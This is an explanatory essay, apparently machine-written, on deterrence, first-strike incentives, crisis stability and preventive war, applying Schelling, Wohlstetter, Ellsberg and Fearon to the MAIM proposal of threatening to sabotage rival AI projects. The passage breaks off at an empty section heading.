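# First-strike threats, crisis instability and the pressure to disable a rival's AI before it is too late

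## Deterrence, first strikes and threats that expire

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by making it expect to lose by doing it. In international politics, that something is usually an attack, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on the threat of retaliation. Governments also threaten to strike first, for example to destroy a rival's missiles before launch or a reactor before it yields a bomb, and hope that the warning alone will make the rival back down. This may sometimes work, but a rival that expects to be attacked while it waits has less reason to wait. If the target is a technology still under construction, the threat works only until the rival completes it, so both sides face a deadline.

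Advanced AI has revived interest in deterrence and first strikes. Under a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. The reasoning behind such a threat, and much of the case against it, predates advanced AI by decades.

### Punishment, denial and belief

A state can deter a rival by punishment, threatening further harm so that the rival might regret the forbidden act even if it succeeded. It can also deter by denial, threatening to make the act itself fail. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives an example of each: economic sanctions in response to an invasion are punishment, while arming the likely victim is denial. Denial, where a state can manage it, tends to be steadier and less escalatory.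 Its weakness is that it has to promise near-certain failure, because an aggressor that expects only delay may well go ahead. A threat to wreck a rival's laboratory is a threat of denial, so it has the same weakness. If the rival can rebuild in three months, the state making the threat must either keep striking or add some punishment.

Neither kind of threat works on a rival that does not believe it. The think tank Defense Priorities (2025) divides this belief into capability and will, meaning that the rival must think the threatener can do what it says and that it would. In the 1950s the United States had the capability, but its will was increasingly in doubt. It had threatened massive nuclear retaliation even for provocations that affected only its peripheral interests. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, described how the threat lost its force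 once Soviet nuclear weapons could do tremendous damage to the United States in return. Few people could imagine an American president accepting that damage over a minor dispute.

For a threat to work, the rival must also believe that it will be safe if it complies. The economist Thomas Schelling reached this point in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), by separating coercion from brute force. Brute force takes or destroys something whatever the victim wants, while coercion works by influencing the victim's choices, so the victim must have a choice to make. Prison, for example, succeeds as confinement by holding many criminals, but it succeeds as a threat when it deters enough people that it has to hold few.

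A strike that disables a weapon is brute force in this sense, and the threat of such a strike is coercion. A government prepares for both in the same way, so a rival that sees the aircraft, the agents or the malicious software has to guess whether the government is backing a warning or preparing to carry out a strike it has already decided on.

The rival must also know which act would trigger the attack. This red line may be announced or implied, but it is rarely sharp. In *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, Schelling compared the problem to forbidding a child to go in the water. The child dips its feet from the bank, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single step seems serious enough to argue over. Research programmes tend to advance in small steps like these, whereas an invasion has a recognisable beginning.

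### The ability to strike second

A first strike is an attack made before the other side has attacked, whether by bombing, sabotage or cyberattack. Wohlstetter disagreed with the many Western commentators who thought in the late 1950s that neither side would dare strike first, because nuclear weapons on both sides had made doing so suicidal almost automatically. His reasons shaped nuclear strategy for the rest of the century.

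The journalist Richard Rovere argued that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles with warheads, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be folly because ten hydrogen bombs are terrible enough. Wohlstetter replied that the bombs would probably never reach their targets. He put the odds of a bomber surviving the attack directed at it at about one in a million, even if the ten were spread over ten sites in very strong shelters. Deterrence depends on the force that would survive an enemy attack, and even a large arsenal may be wiped out if it is parked in the open.

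The surviving force must also have operated through years of peace without ruinous cost or accidents. Its commanders must survive the attack and be able to decide on retaliation and get the order to their forces. The bombers or missiles must then reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. An attacker can plan its strike to exploit the weakest of these stages. A state has a second-strike capability if its forces would get through all of them and could retaliate severely after a first strike.

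Wohlstetter also described a situation in which each side can destroy the other's forces and society by shooting first. The two sides are then like gunfighters in a Western. Shooting first is the only reasonable hope of survival, and delay is extraordinarily risky even for a gunfighter who would much rather not fight. In later terminology, each side has a huge first-strike advantage, which is the gap between how it fares if it strikes first and how it fares if its rival does. Crisis stability is the opposite condition, in which neither side gains by striking first even when it fears war. Even without trust or friendship, a crisis can be stable if going second is survivable enough, and going first unrewarding enough, that a frightened government can risk waiting.

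Arms control took on the same aim. Schelling (1960) described a shift in thinking towards retaliatory forces that would be more secure, under less pressure to strike quickly before they were destroyed, and less able to profit from a surprise attack. The last goal is odd because it requires a state to give up some of its power to win a war by starting it, on the grounds that this power frightens the other side into attacking first.

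Governments did not follow this advice consistently. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Michael Mazarr concedes that both superpowers toyed with weapons and doctrines suited to striking first. He still argues that the Cold War nuclear peace rested on secure retaliation, not on a standing threat of preemption.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

States that strike first usually give one of two reasons. A state attacks preemptively when it believes its rival is about to attack, and preventively when it expects the rival to be stronger later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, gives Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 as the model of preemption. Israel expected a coordinated assault by its neighbours and attacked first. For prevention, the study cites Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, which Israel attacked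 because it feared what Iraq might do years later with a bomb.

The law generally accepts true preemption as self-defence and rejects prevention. Preemptive wars are also very rare. RAND considers the 1967 Arab-Israeli war arguably the only unambiguous one in a century.

Some attacks, such as Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor, combine a preventive motive with the urgency of preemption. The danger was years away, but Israel believed that only prompt action could remove it, because the opportunity was closing. Threats to disable an unfinished technology tend to put governments in the same position.

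### How the threat can backfire

Suppose two states, A and B, distrust each other, and A announces that it will retaliate if B attacks. B can stay safe by not attacking, and both sides will know whether it has attacked. Each day that B holds back and A does nothing makes B more confident that A won't strike unless B attacks. Schelling noted that the assurance in a deterrent threat becomes more credible over time in this way.

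A might instead threaten to strike first if B comes close to acquiring some dangerous capability. A could then attack B even though B has attacked no one. The timing would depend on A's estimate of B's progress, which B cannot see and which may be wrong. This makes waiting dangerous for B. B could abandon the project, as A wants. It could also hide the work, bury it and spread it over many sites, hurry to finish, or strike first at the forces A would use.

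B's defensive moves then alarm A. Because B works in secret, A cannot tell how far B has got and has to allow for the worst. As B hardens its sites, A's weapons become less useful every month, and B's haste brings the completion date nearer. A now has a stronger reason to strike early, and B can work that out. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, tried to model formally whether this kind of reasoning could lead two rational governments into war.

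An early version of this worry concerned the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was planning to base in Europe, close to the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter warned that missiles so near the enemy might be unable to survive an attack yet well placed to launch a surprise one. Moscow would have trouble telling what they were for. He thought such a force would tend to provoke a general war if it could not strike back. Schelling argued more broadly that an enemy who thinks an attack is coming anyway has a stronger incentive to do what it has been forbidden to do, and to do it sooner.

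First-strike threats may not always backfire. A can pair its threat with an assurance that it will leave B alone if B drops the project. If B believes this, giving up may be its best option, particularly if it has no good way to hide the project, harden it or retaliate. Whether the threat backfires therefore depends heavily on whether B can show that it has stopped. Even a truthful government would find this hard, because work inside a closed building is much harder to observe than an attack.

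### The countdown

In Schelling's account, deterrence has no deadline. A state makes its threat, for example by laying a minefield, and then waits, ideally forever. He contrasted this with compellence, a threat meant to make a rival do something, such as withdraw from a territory. Compellence must have a deadline, or the rival can put off complying indefinitely, but the deadline must leave enough time to comply.

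A threat to disable a rival's technology does not fit neatly under deterrence or compellence. A demand not to build the technology sounds like deterrence, but if the rival has already started, it is really a demand to stop, which is compellence. The threat also has a deadline, which depends on how fast the rival's engineers work rather than on a date the threatener chose.

A "countdown clock" is the time left before such a threat stops working because the rival has finished the technology, hidden it or protected it. The threat of retaliation from a missile submarine will be about as strong next year as it is today. But a threat to bomb a half-built facility becomes useless once the facility has done its work or the rival has moved the equipment under a mountain. Both governments know this, so the threatener sees an option it must use or lose, while the rival sees that it need only hold out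 a little longer and may then be beyond reach. Mazarr raises this difficulty about AI, arguing that a side that could reach superintelligence before the attack came would be able to prevent it.

The period just before the threat expires is likely to be the most dangerous. The threat is more believable then because it is the threatener's last chance to act, but the rival is also closest to its reward, so giving up is hardest. The rival usually knows its own progress better than the threatener, which has to rely on intelligence reports. A threatener that believes it has a month left may strike when it really has three years.

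### Why AI might shorten the last stretch

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. One way AGI could lead to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with little human help. Some authors call this an "intelligence recursion". AI research consists largely of having ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Once AI systems can do all of this well, a developer can run thousands of copies at once, and the improved system they produce then does the next round of research.

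A hypothetical example shows why this matters for the countdown. Suppose the first generation of AI researchers needs twelve months to produce its successor, and each later generation needs half as long as the one before. The first two steps take a year and a half, and the next three take a little over five months. If a foreign intelligence service needed six months after the second step to notice the change, confirm it and persuade its government, its warning would arrive after the fifth step. The halving is an assumption, and the steps could lengthen instead if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

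Specialists disagree about how fast such a recursion would be. Dan Hendrycks, one of the proposers of MAIM, expects it to take months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt it. MIRI reports that others find it plausible that the process would be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. MIRI adds that the help AI gives to AI researchers grows smoothly, so the recursion may have no obvious starting point. Mazarr doubts that there will be a sudden leap. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years often passing before a computational advance leads to a validated discovery or a manufactured product. If he is right, rivals have a long time to act, and there may be no single deadline to fight over.

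But governments will act on what they believe about the pace, and they may be mistaken. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how far AGI would upset the military balance. James Fearon argues that it would not free any state from its vulnerability to nuclear retaliation. Karl Mueller stresses that a state might attack because it fears that its rival is about to gain a disarming capability, even if no such capability is technically possible. Miles Brundage warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to become useless may feel an "imperative to strike first".

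### Belief, deterrence and the risk of war

Disputes about first-strike threats often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the rival believes the threat, whether the threat stops the rival from taking the forbidden action, and whether it makes war more or less likely.

Whether a threat is credible, whether it deters and whether it is worth making are largely separate questions. A government may fully believe that its laboratories will be attacked and continue anyway because it thinks falling behind would be worse, in which case the threat is credible but fails to deter. A threat may also deter and still do more harm than good. For example, it might cut the chance of a rival building some weapon from 50% to 20% but raise the chance of war from 1% to 5%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the weapon and the war would be, and a count of abandoned weapons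 programmes would leave out the added risk of war.

The historical record is also hard to interpret, because we can't observe what a rival would have done without the threat. A rival that never builds the weapon may have given in to the threat, or may never have wanted the weapon much. A rival that speeds up after a threat may be reacting to it, or may have planned to speed up anyway.

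## How mutual fear turns a first-strike advantage into an attack

A government can start a war it does not want if it thinks waiting is even more dangerous. Wohlstetter therefore described deterrence as a matter of comparative risks. He thought Soviet leaders might one day have to compare a nuclear attack with something much worse than peace, such as a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe into the Soviet Union, or an American attack they believed was coming, and that striking first could then be the sensible choice. The commentators he criticised were comparing a nuclear attack with peace. Wohlstetter also doubted that nuclear war had to mean extinction for the attacker. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered well, and a successful surprise attack might leave the United States unable to do even that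 much damage.

The fear of an American attack differs from Wohlstetter's other examples because it could start a war even if it were entirely mistaken. Schelling (1980) illustrated the problem with the example of a burglar in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so. Either may then fire first in self-defense, believing that the other is about to do the same.

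### The threshold for striking

Suppose a government can either strike or wait. If both sides wait, it loses nothing. Striking first costs it F, which includes any retaliation that follows. If it waits and the rival strikes, it loses S. Let p be the chance, in the government's own estimate, that the rival will attack. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × S, while striking costs F, so the government does better by striking when

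p × S > F, or p > F/S.

If S is 100 and F is 40, the government strikes once it puts the chance of attack above 40%. If F rises to 90, it strikes only when that chance exceeds 90%.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, set out this threshold for the superpowers in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and called it the "critical risk". He measured gains and losses from any starting point, so he divided the gap between peace and striking first by the gap between peace and being struck first. If peace counts as zero, the result is F/S. A government may therefore greatly prefer peace to striking first and still strike if it is frightened enough.

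The threshold depends on the ratio of the two costs, whereas the first-strike advantage is the difference between them. If F is 40 and S is 100, the advantage is 60 and the threshold is 40%. Adding 900 to both costs leaves the advantage at 60 but raises the threshold to 94%. An advantage that would be tempting in a conventional war may therefore have little influence when war would be ruinous whichever side struck first. But a government that felt sure of being attacked would still prefer to strike first, because its losses would be slightly smaller.

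Setting the cost of peace at zero is a simplification. Ellsberg noted that a lost limited war, a weakening alliance or an uprising at home could make peace look worse. With F at 40 and S at 100, raising the cost of peace from 0 to 20 lowers the threshold from 40% to 25%, because striking first then costs only 20 more than peace, while being struck costs 80 more. The formula also assumes that striking first costs F whether or not the rival is about to strike. A rival on full alert would probably do more damage in return, which would raise the threshold somewhat.

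Ellsberg applied the formula to the unprotected missiles in Europe that Wohlstetter had criticised. Adding American missiles would raise F only slightly, because Soviet forces could easily destroy them on the ground, but it would raise S sharply, because they could do great damage if the United States fired first. A planner who looked only at F would approve of them, since they would slightly increase the damage the Soviet Union suffered after striking first. But if F goes from 80 to 82 and S from 100 to 160, the Soviet threshold falls from 80% to about 51%. Moscow would also have more reason to expect an attack, because the missiles would improve what Washington could achieve by starting the war.

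Missiles in submarines or strong shelters have the opposite effect. They survive a Soviet attack, which raises F for Moscow, and if they add little to an American first strike, S stays about the same. Once F reaches S, the Soviet Union would gain nothing by striking first, even if it were certain that the United States would attack.

### Schelling's search for a multiplier

The formula treats p as fixed, but p depends on what the rival thinks, and the rival is making the same calculation. Schelling asked whether a small danger on each side could grow as each side took the other's fear into account. He called this a "multiplier" effect and tried to produce it with two rational players.

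He gave each player a probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war. Both players knew both probabilities. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack was worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and simultaneous attacks were worth 0 to each. If the other player attacks with probability p, a player can expect (1 − p) − ph from waiting and (1 − p)h from attacking, so waiting is better as long as p is below 1 − h. If h is 0.5, waiting is better as long as p is below 50%.

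In Schelling's model, mutual fear either left the risk of attack unchanged or led both players to attack, rather than gradually multiplying the risk. When each player had a 20% chance of attacking wrongly, both still did better by waiting, so each player's chance of attacking stayed at 20%. When each had an 80% chance, both attacked deliberately. Schelling also paired a dangerous player at 80% with a safer one at 20%. The safer player attacked in self-defence, and the dangerous player, which would have preferred to wait, foresaw this and attacked too. The result was also all-or-nothing when the players moved in turn and had many chances to attack.

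This is because the players knew so much about each other. If neither would shoot because of the original danger alone, and each knew this, neither had to worry that the other would shoot out of fear. Further layers of "he thinks that I think" added no reason to shoot.

The model also implies that a player can gain by becoming worse at surprise attacks. With h still at 0.5, both players attack if the dangerous one has a 60% chance of attacking wrongly and the safer one has a 20% chance. If the safer player visibly loses its ability to achieve surprise, it no longer has a reason to attack. The dangerous player knows this, so both wait. Schelling compared them to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the firm's vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

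### A spiral with private costs

Real governments know much less about each other than Schelling's players did. Suppose that 10% of opponents attack regardless of what they expect, and the other 90% strike only if they expect to lose less by striking than by waiting. S is 100 for everyone, but each side knows only its own F and considers its rival's equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100.

Every government knows that it faces at least a 10% chance of attack. Waiting therefore carries an expected loss of 10, so a government with an F below 10 is better off striking. These governments make up a tenth of the remaining 90%, which raises the chance of attack to 19%. Governments with an F below 19 are then better off striking too, and the chance rises to 27.1%. Each round raises the chance from p to 0.1 + 0.9p, and it stops growing only at 100%. By the end even a government with an F of 95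 attacks, although it gains very little by going first.

The outcome changes a good deal with the range of possible costs:

| Further rounds of reasoning | F from 0 to 100 | F from 0 to 200 | F from 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 19% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 16.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 46.9% | 18.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 68.6% | 18.2% | 10% |
| 20 | 89.1% | 18.2% | 10% |

If F lies between 50 and 100, nobody finds a 10% danger worth striking over, so the spiral never starts. Any floor above 10 would prevent it. If a rumour caused a panic and pushed the expected chance of attack to 90%, the next rounds of reasoning would lower it to 82%, then to about 68% and 42%, and then back to 10%, as governments worked out that many of their rivals would still be waiting.

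If F can be anything from 0 to 200, half of the governments that are not bent on war would rather suffer a first strike than launch one. A state might have this preference if it would gain nothing militarily by striking a well-protected rival and would lose its allies for having started the war. Such governments never attack, however frightened they are, so the spiral levels off at about 18%.

The 10% who attack regardless start the spiral. Cutting them to 1% slows it, so that ten further rounds bring the danger only to about 10%, but the danger still ends at 100%. Without them, governments that all began by expecting peace would keep expecting it. Secrecy also matters, because if both sides knew that each had an F of 40, they would compare a threshold of 40% with a danger of 10% and wait, much as Schelling's players did.

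Nobody knows the distribution of these costs, and the example assumes a uniform one only to keep the arithmetic simple. The rounds are steps in an argument, not days in a crisis, so a government that thinks only two steps ahead stops at 27.1% and will not reach certainty unless events give it new reasons for alarm. The example does show that a modest danger can be enough to make everyone attack, provided some governments would lose very little by striking first and nobody can tell which ones.

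### Nerves, votes and false alarms

Schelling did find ways to produce his multiplier. In each, a player becomes somewhat more likely to attack as his fear grows, instead of choosing outright between attacking and waiting. The householder, for instance, might be more likely to shoot the more nervous he is. The burglar sees that he is nervous and becomes nervous too, which makes the householder more nervous still.

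A government that decides by vote can behave in a similar way even if every member is rational. Members differ in how much danger they will tolerate before they favour an attack. As the danger grows, more of them favour attacking, and a chance event such as one member's absence is more likely to produce a majority for war. Schelling also pointed out that a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room and which studies their staff have finished.

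His most developed example needs only one rational decision-maker on each side and an imperfect warning system, which can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft or the reverse. For a given budget, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid will therefore demand less evidence before it launches, and accept a higher risk of attacking by mistake. Its rival sees a greater danger and usually does the same.

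Whether mutual fear settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side responds to every extra percentage point of danger by accepting half a point more risk of a mistaken attack. An initial rise of one point on one side then grows to about 1.3 points. If each side responds with 0.9 of a point instead, the rise grows to more than five points. If each responds with one point or more, it never settles.

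Both sides would be safer if both made their warning systems less sensitive. In the simplest symmetrical case, they would do best to agree to have none at all. But such an agreement is very hard to verify, because sensitivity depends partly on how long a commander will wait to be sure, which an inspector cannot see. A violation might be discovered only when it started a war. Schelling suggested that the richer side might instead pay to make the other's warning system less prone to mistakes.

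Wohlstetter saw the same conflict in the operation of American bombers. Keeping them ready to take off made them harder to destroy on the ground, but it also increased the risk of an accidental war. He therefore supported the "fail-safe" rule, under which bombers that took off on a warning would turn back unless they received a positive order to continue. If bombers instead continued unless recalled, a false alarm and a broken radio could send one on to its target. Even a 1% risk of this at each alarm would raise the chance of an accidental war to about 50% after 69 alarms.

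### An index of first-strike stability

By the late 1980s, RAND analysts were applying this kind of comparison to whole arsenals. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defined first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower thinks a crisis would give the other a motive to attack first. Kent and Thaler's 1989 RAND report, *First-Strike Stability*, presents their method more fully and uses nearly the same definition. Because the definition depends on what each government believes about the other, a crisis may be unstable even if neither is tempted to attack, when one wrongly believes that the other is.

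Their calculus compares what a side would lose by striking first (F) with what it could lose by waiting and risking an enemy first strike (S). Dividing F by S gives each side a score, and multiplying the two scores gives an index for the pair. Two sides that each score 0.9 have an index of 0.81, close to the value of 1 at which neither gains anything by going first. If one side's score drops to 0.4, the index drops to 0.36. Two sides that each score 0.6 also have an index of 0.36, so the index alone doesn't show that neither of them is as easily frightened into striking as the side at 0.4.

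An index of this kind measures how the forces would fare in a war, not how likely a crisis or a false alarm is. In another RAND study of the period, Paul Davis treated first-strike stability as the likelihood that neither side would launch a large nuclear attack on the other's homeland over a long period, such as the next hundred years. That likelihood is closer to what most people want to know, but it is much harder to calculate.

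Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of 1988. They also found that merely cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more. Schelling had similarly argued that 200 bombers safe from attack may be as useful as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving. A treaty that removed the safe bombers would shrink both arsenals and make a first strike more attractive.

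Missile defences can have a similarly perverse effect. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, judged the balance robust at the time, but concluded that nationwide defences deployed in competition with the other side's missiles would generally erode it. A simple example suggests why. If each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200, and one side fires all its warheads first, 800 get through. If the victim has 250 warheads left to fire back, only 50 get through, compared with 250 without a defence. The defence stops a fifth of the full attack but four-fifths of the weakened retaliation, so it reduces the damage a side would suffer in return for striking first.

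### Why an advantage need not lead to war

In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Robert Powell (1989) thought that this line of analysis paid too much attention to first-strike advantages. He accepted that even a state that could not escape terrible retaliation might attack if it thought war likely enough, because attacking seemed the least bad option. But he also studied games that are completely stable despite first-strike advantages. He identified four general conditions that together ensure this stability, and concluded that stability depends on the interaction of several factors, only one of which is the first-strike advantage.

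One possible reason is that governments in a crisis can usually give way, an option the F/S calculation leaves out. Suppose again that F is 40 and S is 100, and that a government puts the chance of attack at 50%. Waiting has an expected loss of 50, so striking looks better. But if the government could end the crisis with a concession that meant a loss of 25, it would do that instead. If its rival knows this, the rival has less reason to fear a desperate attack, and so less reason to attack first.

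A concession will not prevent an attack if it would be worse for the government making it than a first strike, or if it comes too late. It also fails if it leaves that government exposed. Schelling warned that two governments may become committed to positions from which neither is willing to back down, particularly if backing down would leave them militarily vulnerable even for a moment. If a state has to stand down its bombers to make peace, and does not trust the other side to stop, it may be safer fighting than conceding.

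A first-strike advantage therefore matters most when a government can neither wait nor back down safely. This helps explain why many crises could pass without a preemptive attack even when one side or both had something to gain from it.

### The case for a credible first strike

Some strategists, the best known being Herman Kahn of RAND, thought that the ability to strike first could make war less likely. Kahn distinguished deterring an attack on the United States itself (Type I deterrence) from deterring extreme provocations against others (Type II). A retaliatory force that could survive a Soviet attack might be enough to protect American cities. But if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe, an American president could protect the allies with nuclear weapons only by using them first. That threat would be believable only if the United States could expect to survive the war that followed.

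Suppose the United States rates the harm of losing its allies at 50 and the harm of starting a nuclear war, F, at 90. It would then rather lose the allies than start the war, and the Soviet Union can work that out. If better weapons and civil defence cut F to 40, the United States would rather go to war, which gives the Soviet Union a reason to leave the allies alone.

Nearly two decades later, Builder (1978) made a similar argument in *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities*. He questioned the common belief that counterforce capability, the ability to attack an enemy's weapons, is inherently destabilising, and wanted the United States to have a credible and advantageous option to strike first. He thought the United States needed this option more than the Soviet Union did because of lasting differences in their vital interests and conventional forces.

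This view has some formal support. Strategists have long suspected that when neither side dares to use nuclear weapons, both feel freer to fight with conventional ones, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. Trager (2024) modelled it in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* by letting each side's incentive to strike first depend on the other's second-strike capability and on what each expects the other to do. In the model, if either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, conventional war becomes dramatically less likely, because governments fear that a small war could turn nuclear.

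Ellsberg rejected Kahn's Type II deterrence. He did not set out his objections at length, but he pointed out that it conflicts with the aim of preventing a Soviet attack. In the example above, if S is 100, cutting the American F from 90 to 40 also cuts the American threshold from 90% to 40%. The United States would then launch on much weaker evidence of danger, which gives Moscow more reason to fear an attack and perhaps to forestall it. General Leslie Groves, whom Schelling quotes, had reached the opposite conclusion to Kahn in 1957. He thought American reluctance to strike first was a military disadvantage but made a Soviet attack much less likely.

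Even if nuclear instability makes conventional war less likely, it may make nuclear war more likely, because the wars that still happen may be more likely to turn nuclear. If instability cuts the chance of a conventional war from 10% to 4%, but raises the chance that such a war turns nuclear from 5% to 25%, the chance of a nuclear war doubles, from 0.5% to 1%. With other numbers it could fall, and we cannot derive the right numbers from a model of the incentives.

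Wohlstetter argued for protecting allies by spending more on conventional forces, including anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles. If these worked, the United States would not have to make its own first strike look attractive. But they would be expensive, and Kahn's supporters could reasonably doubt that the allies would pay for enough of them.

Kahn's position is stronger for a state that also has a secure second-strike force. If most American missiles would survive an attack, a Soviet first strike remains nearly suicidal and the Soviet threshold for launching one stays high, even though Moscow has more to fear from an American first strike. Schelling thought such weapons were safest when they could only retaliate. A missile that can hit cities but cannot damage the enemy's striking force gives its owner no incentive to start a war.

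Other writers make the more modest claim that nuclear superiority helps a state get its way in a crisis. When each side is raising the risk of war in the hope that the other will give in, the side that would suffer less can accept more risk. But the difference may hardly matter if both would suffer catastrophically. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), different historical studies have found that nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on the outcomes of crises. The article attributes the disagreement partly to differences in the logic of crises, so the findings depend on which cases researchers select and how they code them. Such divided evidence is a weak basis for accepting a lower threshold for nuclear war.

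### When a threat makes the victim strike

Some threats to attack give the victim no reason to strike first. Suppose state A threatens to bomb a half-finished weapons plant in state B, and B has 100 missiles that A cannot reach. The raid would destroy the plant but none of the missiles. B could strike as hard after the raid as before it, so it has no need to fire first. B may well retaliate, but A's threat has not made it militarily dangerous to wait.

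If the raid would also cut B's force from 100 missiles to 10, B has to consider using its missiles before it loses them. Schelling held that a balance is stable only when neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back. A threat to destroy that ability gives the threatened side a much stronger motive to attack than a threat only to hurt it.

B could have another reason to strike first if A's bombers stood unprotected on a few airfields, because destroying them might save the plant. This reason also depends on vulnerable weapons, but here they belong to A, the side making the threat. If A could raid the plant from submarines that B could not find, B would start a war by striking first and still lose the plant.

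In each case, B's decision depends on what it believes about the raid. A may intend to hit only the plant, but B has to decide while the aircraft are on their way, and it may suspect that they are the first wave of a larger attack. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack will destroy 90 of its missiles, its expected loss from waiting is 27 missiles. A can promise that the raid will be limited, but it would make the same promise if it were planning to disarm B. The promise is even harder to believe if the plant is next to a missile base, or if A would have to disable B's radar and command network to reach it.

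## How a closing window changes the decision to strike

A rival that is building a weapon will be stronger next year than it is today, and both governments know it. The threatener then has to decide when to strike as well as whether to. It may even strike without ever expecting the rival to attack. Under the F/S threshold, a government that sees no danger of attack has no reason to strike first, so a preventive attack must have some other motive.

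### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why states fight even though war destroys things both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement both would prefer. One of his explanations is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, which can give its rival a motive to strike before the window closes.

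In his model, two states divide something valuable in every period, such as the income from a territory. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on. The rising state would win a war now with probability p₁, and from the next period with a higher probability p₂. War costs the declining state c, and both states value each period at a fraction δ of the one before. The declining state attacks at once if

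δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose the territory yields 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so that owning it forever is worth 10. War would cost the declining state 2, and the rising state's chance of winning is 30% this year and 60% from next year. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70% chance of gaining 10, which is worth 5 after subtracting the cost of war. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most all of this year's income, worth 1. From next year, the declining state would expect only 2 from fighting, so the rising state needs to offer it only 0.2 a year to prevent a war, which is worth 1.8 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.8, less than the 5 from fighting now, so the declining state attacks.

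Both sides could do better than by fighting. If the declining state kept 60% of the income permanently, it would have 6 instead of 5, and the rising state would have 4 instead of the 3 or less it could expect from a war. But whatever the rising state promises this year, it could demand 80% next year, and the declining state would have to agree.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning went from 30% to 60% in ten yearly steps of three points, the declining state would not attack at any step. Each year's loss would be small enough for the rising state to compensate its rival out of that year's income, giving it 77% of that income in the first year and gradually less after that. This is one reason it matters so much whether AI capabilities will advance suddenly or gradually.

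In this account the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion. The two governments agree about their relative strength and understand each other's motives perfectly, so the war does not depend on a mistake. The declining state also has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to fight next year rather than give in. If it could, the rising state could not raise its demands, and a war this year would be unnecessary.

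Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon was more cautious. He thought fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk a general war in 1914, but that they seem to have hoped Russia would back down, so the preventive motive probably combined with other causes. Powell (2006) later argued that preventive wars and preemptive attacks share the same basic mechanism.

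The model may also predict too much war, because it assumes that both states know how their relative power will change. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in that model, but less often, because states keep revising their estimates and allow for error. A government that isn't sure its rival will overtake it has less reason to start a war now. But uncertainty about what the rival is secretly building can have the opposite effect.

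### Arming in secret

Fearon's model takes the shift in power as given, but a government chooses whether to start a weapons programme, and it might choose differently under threat. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, found that peace prevails when everyone can see the decision to arm. In that case a first-strike threat works as intended. The rival doesn't build the weapon because it expects that doing so would bring a preventive war, so the threatener has nothing to attack.

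If the rival can arm in secret, it may try to finish the weapon and present it as a fait accompli. Its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

How much evidence a government needs before striking depends on how much harm it would suffer from striking and how likely the strike is to work. Suppose the rival's success would do the government 100 units of harm, while a strike would do it 20 and work 80% of the time. Striking is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is arming exceeds 25%, because 25% of 80% of 100 is 20. A government that struck whenever its estimate was just above that threshold would attack a country that was not arming about three times out of four. If better weapons cut the harm from striking to 8, the threshold falls to 10%, and about nine in ten strikes made near it would hit a country that was not arming. A better ability to strike may therefore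 lead a government to attack on weaker evidence.

Openness also has limits as a remedy. In this theory, it keeps the peace because the threatener would attack a rival it saw arming, so a rival that expects no attack can still arm openly.

### When no news is bad news

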